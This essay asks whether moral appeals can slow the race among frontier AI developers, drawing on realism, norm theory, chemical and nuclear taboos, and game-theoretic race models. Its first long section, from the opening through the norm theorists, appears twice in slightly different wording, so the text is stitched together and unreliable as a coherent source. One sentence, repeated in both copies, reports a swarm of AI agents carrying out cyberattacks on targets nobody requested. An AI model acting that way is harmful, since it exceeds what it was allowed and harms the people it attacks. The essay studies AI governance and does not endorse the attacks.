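# Can moral persuasion change what competing AI developers do?

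## What it would mean for moral persuasion to work

Moral persuasion means changing what someone does by giving ethical reasons or invoking shared standards, without force or payment. Campaigners used it against slavery and for women's suffrage, and diplomats and scientists have used it to restrain weapons. In the 2020s, people also began to use it on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Employees, outside critics and rival executives have urged these companies to slow down, arguing that the technology could do very great harm. Whether such appeals change anything matters most when heeding them would put a company behind competitors that ignore them.

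On 12 September 2026, leaders of all four companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the appeal, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still faced those competitors in September, so either an argument had moved the executives, something else had, or agreeing required less of them than it appeared to.

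A developer that holds back a model for extra months of testing gives its rivals those months to sell theirs, recruit the researchers who want to work on the best system, and train the next one. ABC News reported other pressures in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI had ruled one out for that year. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, described each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Even a joint American slowdown has a limit. Amodei conceded, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

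### Four things that look like moral persuasion

A company can hold back for reasons that have little to do with ethics, and from outside this may look exactly like moral restraint. The usual reasons are self-interest, reaction to an accident, legal threats and public relations. All four were present in September 2026.

Developers sometimes show restraint for commercial reasons, as when one delays a faulty model because customers would return it. The September appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also relies on commercial interest. In it, Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, an executive could sign up without any moral motive, given some confidence that the others would slow down as well.

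Accidents also change minds. Amodei proposes a slowdown partly because of AI's growing role in building its own successors, and partly because of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Fear after a near miss is prudence, and it can fade as the memory does. But in practice it is hard to separate from ethics, because people are often more willing to listen to a moral argument after an accident.

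The threat of legislation can also change what companies do, and a company that acts a month before a law would compel it to is responding to force, even if only in anticipation. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced systems illegal.

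Public relations is the easiest of the four, since it requires only words. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise the whole episode would prove to be a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain) or an election stunt. Quartz had already called an earlier essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI partly "a positioning statement". Neither remark proves bad faith, though slowing down, as Sacks dared the companies to do, would be evidence of good faith.

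Reputation is the difficult case. Suppose a company keeps a safeguard because its engineers would resign if it didn't. The company's motive is selfish, but the engineers would resign only because they have been persuaded that the safeguard is right. It seems fair to count this as indirect moral persuasion, since the company keeps the safeguard because people other than its chief executive were convinced by an ethical reason. A fine is different because it affects the company regardless of what anyone believes.

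### The realist case against

People have long doubted that moral appeals work between rivals. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides recounts a negotiation between Athens and the island of Melos, which wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, saying that right "is only in question between equals in power", and told the Melians to talk about what was feasible. So the Melians appealed to Athens's self-interest. They argued that Athens should preserve the custom of letting people in danger appeal to fairness, because it might fall one day and need that custom itself. The argument failed, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children as slaves.

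The Athenian envoys say that anyone with their power would act as they do, the Melians included. Developers who defend their speed by pointing to what a rival would do in their place are using a milder form of this argument. But the envoys also allow that questions of right can arise between equals, and the leading AI companies are much closer to being equals than Athens and Melos were.

Modern realism, the school of thought that explains world politics by competition for power and security, rests less on the strong bullying the weak and more on uncertainty. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions:

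- States have no "higher ruling body" above them. Realists call this anarchy, and they do not mean chaos by it.
- Every state has some capacity to attack others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may in any case change.
- The most basic motive of states is survival.
- States think strategically about how to survive, though they make mistakes.

A state that restrains itself on principle therefore risks its survival, because it cannot know that others will do the same and has nobody to call on if they don't. Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, but argues that security competition limits how far they do, and that the rules they agree on reflect the balance of power without doing much to change it. More than thirty years later, Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats great-power competition as endemic. A summary under the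 same title in the magazine India's World quotes the core of the argument, that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

Anthropic's executive gave more or less the same reason for dropping the pause promise, except that it was about developers staying at the frontier rather than states surviving.

### The reply from norm theorists

Norm theorists answer that the realists take what actors want for granted, when they need to explain how actors come to want it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A norm differs from other rules because it carries a sense of "ought". People who break it meet disapproval, and people who keep it earn praise or, if the norm is very well established, no reaction.

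On their account, a successful norm passes through three stages, each driven by different motives. It emerges when what they call norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper conduct, persuade a first group of states. One was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. It is hard to explain what such people do without altruism or conviction. If enough states join, the norm "cascades". The early adopters and their allies press the rest through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions, and governments give way because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, actors internalise the norm. They follow it because of professional training and habit, and hardly anyone debates it.

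The turning point between the first two stages rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those then existing, and about forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. Sixty states backed a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has a theory of why norms reach the turning point when they do. Many never reach it. The temperance movement failed, even though it shared many of its organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

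A threshold of one third means little in an industry with a handful of leading firms, because a third of them is one or two companies. The other criterion applies better to AI. It concerns critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose; a country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. Even then, the cascade did not need every critical state, since the United States stayed outside the mine treaty. Petrova, who studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that norms can take off *because* great powers oppose them. That is encouraging for campaigners, but I doubt anyone should rely on it for AI.

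## What it would mean for moral persuasion to work

Moral persuasion means changing what someone does by giving ethical reasons or invoking shared standards, without force or payment. Campaigners used it against slavery and for women's suffrage, and diplomats and scientists have used it to limit weapons. In the 2020s, people began using it on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Employees, outside critics and rival executives have urged these companies to slow down, arguing that the technology could do very great harm. Whether these appeals work matters most when a company that heeds them would fall behind competitors that don't.

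Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September 2026. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Seven months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic still had competitors in September, so either an argument had moved the executives, or something else had, or agreeing required less of them than it appeared to.

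A developer that spends extra months testing a model gives its rivals those months to sell theirs, recruit researchers who want to work on the best system, and train the next one. ABC News reported other pressures in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The White House does not want the United States to lose its edge over China, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for share offerings that could break records, though OpenAI had ruled one out for that year. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed in July, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Even a joint American slowdown would be limited. Amodei conceded, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that democracies can slow only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

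### Four things that look like moral persuasion

A company can hold back for reasons that have little to do with ethics, and the result may look the same from outside. The usual reasons are self-interest, reaction to an accident, legal threats and public relations. All four were possible motives in September 2026.

Restraint is sometimes in a developer's commercial interest, as when it delays a faulty model because customers would reject it. Amodei (2026) makes a commercial argument in the September appeal itself, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claiming that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If so, an executive could sign up without any moral motive, given some confidence that the others would slow down as well.

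Accidents also change minds. Amodei gives two reasons for proposing a slowdown: AI's growing part in building its own successors, and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Fear after a near miss is prudence, and it can fade with the memory. In practice, though, it is hard to separate from ethics, because an accident often makes people listen to a moral argument they hadn't listened to before.

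A company that changes course a month before a law would make it do so has also responded to force, if only in anticipation. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Legislators were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced systems illegal.

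Public relations is the easiest of the four, since it requires only words. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the whole episode would be a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain) or an election stunt. Quartz had already described an earlier essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI as partly "a positioning statement". Neither remark proves bad faith, but slowing down, as Sacks dared the companies to do, would be evidence of good faith.

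Reputational pressure is hard to classify. Suppose a company keeps a safeguard because its engineers would resign if it didn't. The company's motive is selfish, but the engineers would resign only because they think the safeguard is right, and at some point somebody persuaded them of that. It seems fair to count this as indirect moral persuasion, since the ethical reason convinced the engineers rather than the chief executive. A fine is different, because the company has to pay it whatever anyone believes.

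### The realist case against

People have long doubted that moral appeals work between rivals. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides recounts a negotiation between Athens and the small island of Melos, which wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, saying that right "is only in question between equals in power", and told the Melians to talk about what was feasible. The Melians then recast their plea as advice, arguing that Athens should preserve the custom of letting people in danger appeal to fairness because Athens might fall one day and need it. The argument failed, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children as slaves.

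The Athenian envoys say that anyone with their power, including the Melians, would do the same. Developers who defend their speed by pointing to what a rival would do in their place are making a milder form of this argument. But the envoys also allow that questions of right can arise between equals, and the leading AI companies are much closer to being equals than Athens and Melos were.

Modern realism, the school of thought that explains world politics by competition for power and security, depends less on the strong bullying the weak and more on uncertainty. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, starts from five assumptions:

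- States have no "higher ruling body" above them. Realists call this anarchy, and they do not mean chaos by it.
- Every state has some capacity to attack others.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions, which may in any case change.
- The most basic motive of states is survival.
- States think strategically about how to survive, though they make mistakes.

A state that restrains itself on principle therefore risks its survival. It cannot know that others will do the same, and it has nobody to call on if they don't. Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, but argues that security competition limits this cooperation and that the rules states agree on reflect the balance of power and do little to change it. More than thirty years later, Mearsheimer (2026), in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, still treats great-power competition as endemic. A summary under the same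 title in the magazine India's World quotes the core of the argument, that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

Anthropic's executive gave more or less this reason for dropping the pause promise, but about developers staying at the frontier instead of states surviving.

### The reply from norm theorists

Norm theorists reply that realists take an actor's preferences for granted when they need to explain how those preferences form. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. A sense of "ought" sets norms apart from other rules. People who break a norm meet disapproval, while those who follow it earn praise, or no reaction at all once the norm has become second nature.

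On their account, a successful norm passes through three stages, each driven by different motives. It emerges when norm entrepreneurs, people with strong views about proper conduct, persuade a first group of states. One such person was Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found what became the Red Cross. The actions of norm entrepreneurs are hard to explain without altruism or conviction. If enough states adopt the norm, it "cascades". The early adopters and their allies press the rest through praise, censure and sometimes sanctions, and governments give way because they want to look legitimate, to belong, and to think well of themselves. In the last stage, actors internalise the norm. Professional training and habit sustain it, and hardly anyone debates it any more.

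Norms rarely tip from emergence to cascade before about a third of states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those in existence, then spread to some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. Sixty states backed a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink say that nobody has a theory of why norms tip when they do. Many never tip. The temperance movement, for example, failed even though it shared many organisers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

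A threshold of one third means little in an industry with a handful of leading firms, where it amounts to one or two companies. The other criterion, which concerns critical states, carries over better. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither made nor used land mines was not critical to banning them. Even so, the cascade did not need every critical state, since the United States stayed outside the mine treaty. Petrova, who studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that norms can even take off *because* great powers oppose them. That finding applies poorly to a race. Most governments could give up mines without being in more danger because the United States kept its own, but a developer that slows while one strong rival does not may lose its place, so a single hold-out matters much more.

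A cascade spreads through social pressure as much as through reasons. Risse (2000), in *Let's Argue!*, tries to isolate the role of reasons by distinguishing arguing from bargaining. People who bargain trade threats and promises to get what they already want, while people who argue are willing to revise their own interests and yield to a better reason. To argue in this sense, people need to share a good deal of experience and assumptions and treat each other as equals. Executives who come from the same research community may find this easier than diplomats do.

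Persuasion is hard to tell apart from bargaining, because a hard bargainer gives reasons too. Ulbert, Risse and Müller (2004) applied this theoretical distinction to the study of negotiations in *Arguing and Bargaining in Multilateral Negotiations*. A later critique, *The false promise of the better argument*, argues that looking for genuine persuasion is hopeless because it is "neither observable nor knowable", and that scholars who detect it are relying on their own view of which argument was better. This is too strong if it means that motives leave no evidence at all, but it is a good reason to look at what a company did, and in what circumstances, before asking what its chief executive sincerely believed.

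### The taboos against chemical and nuclear weapons

The best evidence that norms can restrain actors with a great deal to lose comes from chemical and nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, ask why states have so rarely used chemical weapons since the First World War and have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Deterrence, the usual answer, does not explain the cases where a state had no retaliation in kind to fear. American forces did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels in the Pacific, where it would have been very effective. The United States held a virtual monopoly on nuclear weapons for about a decade and still did not use them in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Dien Bien Phu. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, adds the case of Britain, which did not use nuclear weapons in the Falklands War.

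Accident and commercial self-interest helped produce the taboo on chemical weapons, which later governments treated as a moral rule. Delegates at The Hague banned asphyxiating shells in 1899, before anyone had developed one, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, the American and British chemical lobbies exaggerated the menace of gas to win tariffs and preserve chemical warfare departments, which frightened the public into wanting gas outlawed. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use against the unanimous advice of an expert subcommittee. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 built on that text. The nuclear taboo also has mixed origins. Tannenwald, in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, credits both a global grassroots movement and Cold War politics.

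States have broken the chemical taboo, most notably Italy in Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Price and Tannenwald point to how states excused their use of gas. In the First World War, Germany argued openly that gas was no crueller than shellfire. Iraq admitted nothing until the last year of its war, then claimed self-defence while endorsing the general rule. Price and Tannenwald read this as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. Perhaps it had, but the improvement was in what Iraq said, and Iraq still used gas. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not rank as a civilised nation, which implies that the norm protected only nations regarded as civilised. The American Legion (2013) contrasts the Reagan administration, which played down Iraq's chemical attacks, with the Obama administration, which insisted on a "red line" in Syria, and concludes that a taboo needs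 someone to uphold it when others violate it.

Realists have three replies. Deterrence still explains much of the record, including the superpowers' restraint for most of the Cold War. Gas depends on the wind and is hard to transport, so armies may have given up something they did not much want. And the United States never faced a war in which its vital interests depended on using a nuclear weapon, so nobody has put the taboo to a hard test.

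Price and Tannenwald grant that deterrence sometimes worked, but reply that armed forces judged gas useful on many occasions. They concede more on the hard test than they seem to notice. They say the objection "may be true" but misses the interesting fact that American leaders once considered using nuclear weapons for quite modest stakes and later found it almost unthinkable. That shows a real change in attitude, but not whether the attitude would survive a threat to something vital. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) gives a reason for doubt from the same theatre as their best chemical case. In 1945 General George Marshall proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese. Dolan argues that a taboo can stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm.

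### Where companies differ from states

Companies in one country have a ruling body above them, so Mearsheimer's first assumption doesn't apply to them. A government can bind every domestic developer at once, which removes the fear that restraint will only help a domestic rival. A government can also make restraint harder. If it wants to stay ahead of a foreign power, it may prefer its companies to race. Competition law may also forbid rivals to agree on a slower pace, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Altman, however, said that OpenAI need not wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, ABC News reported.

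A developer that falls behind also risks less than a state does. It may lose revenue, staff or its independence, but it will not be invaded. Its employees can leave for a competitor far more easily than citizens can leave a country, so a developer that ignores their moral opinions may lose them. Developers do face almost the same uncertainty as states, since a company cannot be sure what its rivals are training or what they intend. The full realist account applies again between American and Chinese developers, because no government has authority over both.

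The contrast is also less sharp than it looks. Finnemore and Sikkink cite legal scholars who find that domestic law relies heavily on norms, and who study cases such as the end of duelling among Southern gentlemen in the United States. Moral persuasion can therefore still matter where there is a government, though it is harder to tell which of the two changed people's behaviour.

### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish moral persuasion from things that resemble it. The absence of American gas attacks in the Pacific during World War II illustrates each one.

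*Did the norm conflict with advantage?* If restraint required no sacrifice or was profitable, the case is weak evidence that moral persuasion works. In the Pacific war, restraint meant giving up a military advantage, because gas would have helped against entrenched troops. An AI developer faces a similar conflict when it considers delaying a release, refusing a contract or keeping a safeguard that customers dislike while a rival is ready to take the business.

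One test of moral persuasion is whether it changed conduct or only words. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. When the United States justified keeping land mines in Korea, the justification was evidence that a norm against them existed, even though the country's conduct hadn't changed. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's public explanation for dropping its pause promise suggests that people expected it to keep such promises. The Pacific case provides evidence about conduct, because the United States did not use the gas.

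*Would it have changed anyway?* This question is usually the hardest to answer, because we can't observe what would have happened without the moral argument. Fear of retaliation does not explain why American forces didn't use gas in the Pacific, but they were also poorly prepared for chemical warfare, which could explain it. Price and Tannenwald reply that long-standing disapproval of gas was one reason armies had never prepared to use it. For AI companies, the rival explanations are a recent accident, a pending law or a product that was not ready, and the order of events is often the best evidence for deciding between them.

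One test of moral persuasion is whether the change lasts under pressure. A company that makes a promise while comfortably ahead has not yet faced the situation the promise was meant for. Marshall's proposal came late in a long and bloody war, after the rule had held for years, and it suggests that American restraint was weaker than the clean record implies. A developer faces the equivalent moment when a competitor pulls ahead, or when a large customer asks for something the company said it would not do.

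## How much moral weight it takes to stop a race

A developer that holds back gives up some of its chance of winning, so it needs a reason that outweighs the loss. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to calculate how strong that reason has to be. The model below uses two developers and invented numbers, and it doesn't predict what any real company will do. It shows which quantities a moral appeal has to change and how they affect the strength of the reason needed.

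### Two developers, one choice

Each developer either races or holds back to do safety work that slows it down. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The winner gets a prize V worth 100, which stands for the revenue, talent and influence that go to the leader. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.8.

Racing also raises the probability of a disaster, from 0.02 if both developers hold to 0.10 if one races and 0.15 if both race. Each developer loses L in a disaster, whoever caused it. A developer that holds gains m, the value it places on doing right or on the reputation that comes with it. If m is 10, the developer would give up a tenth of the prize to hold.

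A developer's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus the chance of disaster times L, plus m if it holds.

| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 50 − 0.02L + m | 20 − 0.10L + m |
| **Race** | 80 − 0.10L | 50 − 0.15L |

If the rival holds, racing adds 30 to a developer's expected winnings, adds 0.08L to its expected losses, and forfeits m. Racing is then the better choice if 30 > 0.08L + m. If the rival races, racing still adds 30 to expected winnings but adds only 0.05L to expected losses, because the rival has already created much of the danger. Racing is then the better choice if 30 > 0.05L + m, which is easier to meet and is the logic behind "if we don't, they will".

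The model assumes that the developers are identical, know all the numbers, and can only hold or race. It also assumes that no government steps in and no third company is waiting to overtake them both. The arithmetic counts the disaster separately from the prize, so a developer can win the prize and suffer the disaster too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) analyse a table with the same structure in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* and acknowledge similar simplifications. They point out that real cooperation comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without ever deciding to, and that it may be unclear whether a company has kept an agreement.

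### How large m has to be

When L is 200, a disaster is twice as bad for each developer as winning is good. With m at zero, each can expect 46 if both hold and 20 if both race. If only one races, it gets 60 and the other gets nothing. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both race, even though each would do better if both held. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma.

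Racing remains the better choice, whether the rival races or holds, until m reaches 14. Above 20, holding is better in both cases. Between 14 and 20, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will.

So the moral reason doesn't have to be worth as much as the prize, or even the 30 points that racing adds. A developer's own fear of disaster offsets 16 of those points if the rival holds and 10 if the rival races, so m has to offset only the remaining 14 or 20. The worse the disaster would be for the developer, the smaller m needs to be.

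| Cost of disaster, L | m needed to hold against a holder | m needed to hold against a racer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 22 | 25 |
| 200 | 14 | 20 |
| 300 | 6 | 15 |
| 400 | none | 10 |
| 500 | none | 5 |

Above L = 600, fear of disaster is enough by itself.

Just below L = 375, two developers with m at zero race even though both expect to lose. At L = 350, each expects to lose 2.5 if both race and to gain 43 if both hold, but racing is still the better choice whether the rival races or holds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar region from a more elaborate model and calls it the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though achieving it has negative expected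 value. In the two-developer model, a small moral weight also has the most effect just below L = 375. At L = 350, an m just above 2 is enough to make mutual holding stable.

### Which game are developers playing?

At L = 400 the two developers are in an assurance game even if neither cares about ethics at all. If both hold, each gets 42, and a developer that switched to racing would get only 40, so neither has a reason to switch. But if one races, the other gets −20 by holding and −10 by racing, so it does better to race too.

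A developer therefore has to judge the probability p that its rival will hold. By holding, it gains 2 if the rival also holds and loses 10 if the rival races. Holding is the better choice when 2p > 10(1 − p), so p must be above 83%. With m = 5, the developer gains 7 by holding against a holder and loses 5 against a racer, so p only has to be above 42%. At L = 200, m = 5 would have changed nothing, because it is well below the 14 needed there.

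Two of the executives have described preferences of this kind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Hassabis answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These answers committed neither man to anything, since nobody was offering such a pause. Still, an executive in a prisoner's dilemma who answered frankly and considered only his company's advantage would have said no.

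Researchers disagree about which game describes the race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the contest between two economies as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a side that pauses alone always loses. These payoffs leave out disaster, which is like setting L at zero in the table above, where morality would have to supply all 30 points.

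*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the risk of catastrophe back to the model. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets zero. A side that builds it either wins, gaining W, or causes a catastrophe, losing D. If the rival pauses, building is worse in expectation than pausing once the probability of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is ninety-nine times W. A commenter reasonably objected that executives may expect superintelligence to save them personally from ageing and death, which would make W much larger for them than it looks from outside.

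*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies how much a country loses by coming second. A country beaten by a rival whose AI is safe gets a payoff of 1 − W, where W here is the size of the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. When W is small, second place is nearly as good as first, so countries have little reason to take risks for the lead. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race, arguing in part that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

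Much of this disagreement is about how bad disaster would be compared with losing. Stopping a race by moral argument is much harder if *Some Simple Economics of AGI* is right than if the LessWrong post is.

### What persuasion can change

An appeal to a developer can act on its beliefs about danger, on its values, or on its expectations of others.

Changing a developer's beliefs about danger means convincing it that disaster would be worse than it had thought, or that racing makes disaster more likely. Raising its estimate of L from 200 to 400 turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game even if m stays at zero. This kind of persuasion appeals to prudence, although the people doing it often have moral reasons.

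It also has to reach both developers. Suppose one believes that L is 400 while the other still believes it is 200. If the unconvinced developer's m is zero, it will race whatever the other does. If the convinced developer knows this, its best reply is to race too, unless its own m is above 10. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that when some companies see less risk than others, the cautious ones have more reason to expect that nobody will reciprocate their restraint.

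Changing a developer's values can mean raising m directly or getting the developer to count harm to other people. So far, L has included only the developer's own losses from a disaster. If everyone else would lose a total of 10,000, a developer that gave those losses just 2% of the weight it gives its own would add 200 to L, again raising it from 200 to 400. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that firms care only about their own profits, but notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if they took any of society's losses into account.

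Hostility between rivals is another value that persuasion might change. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of an AI race around it. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

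If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams run a 50% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity removes that risk, but with five teams it only cuts the risk from 80% to 60%. In this model, better relations between rivals can reduce risk as much as caution can, provided there are few rivals.

Changing expectations works differently, because a developer in an assurance game already wants to hold if its rival will. It needs to be convinced that the rival feels the same way, and a public norm or joint statement can help. In the prisoner's dilemma at L = 200 and m = 0, however, expectations don't change a developer's choice, because it gains 14 by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold.

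Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- more trust that others will cooperate;
- larger gains from cooperating together;
- smaller losses from cooperating alone;
- smaller gains from exploiting someone else's cooperation;
- larger losses when everybody defects.

Trust and the other four factors reinforce each other. A company that sees a rival's incentives to cooperate improve has more reason to trust it, and visibly trusting a rival gives that rival a reason to trust back. Distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. In the model, a developer that constantly hears that its rivals have an m of zero will lower its p.

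The reputational part of m may depend on what others do. Critics can shame a company that races alone, but they will find it harder to single one out if every company races. Suppose that holding earns m only when the rival also holds. If the rival races, a developer will then race too when 30 > 0.05L, the same condition as without m. Such a reputational reward can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but it can't make a developer hold alone. Holding alone requires either a conviction that doesn't depend on what rivals do or an audience that rewards lone restraint.

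### Why more rivals make it harder

Suppose that a developer has four rivals and that any one of them can spoil the arrangement by racing. If each is 90% likely to hold and they decide independently, the probability that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or 66%. That is below the 83% confidence a developer needed at L = 400 and m = 0, although a single rival that was 90% likely to hold would be enough. If the payoffs stay the same, each of the four would have to be about 96% likely to hold, or about 80% with m = 5.

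Assuming that companies decide independently is a strong assumption. Executives watch each other, so a visible defection could lead the others to race, while a joint announcement could help them all hold back. But a race is still harder to stop with more companies, since each one might race.

In most published models, having more competitors makes a race more dangerous, though the reasons differ. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually raises the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed.

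In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a model to calculate how much one more month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, before each lab would accept it. The reduction must be at least 0.050 with two labs, 0.083 with three, and 0.106 with four. Under a rule binding all the labs and set to maximise their joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. A lab deciding alone requires a larger reduction because it captures all the benefit of its own speed but bears only a share of the danger.

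Gan also calculates how much one lab can reduce the risk by slowing down alone. Three labs racing at full speed run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one slows to the pace that would be best for the three jointly, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, it would fall to 6%. One lab acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the possible reduction, which is much less than a common rule would achieve but still meaningful. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. That follows for labs like those in Gan's model, which have no moral stake (no m), choose their pace once and for all, and cannot punish a rival that breaks its pledge.

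### Why checking helps, and when it doesn't

Verification makes rivals more reliable. If outside checks raised the chance that each of the four rivals holds back from 90% to 97%, the chance that all four do would rise from 66% to 89%, which is above the 83% threshold even without any moral weight. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing access close to an employee's, could provide such checks.

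In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% when nobody knows anyone's capability and 67% when everybody does, because a leader who knows a competitor is close cuts corners to stay ahead. This is compatible with the two-developer model, where verification reveals only whether a rival is holding. Revealing that without also revealing capability may be difficult in practice, since an evaluator who can see whether a company has slowed down can probably also see how far ahead it is.

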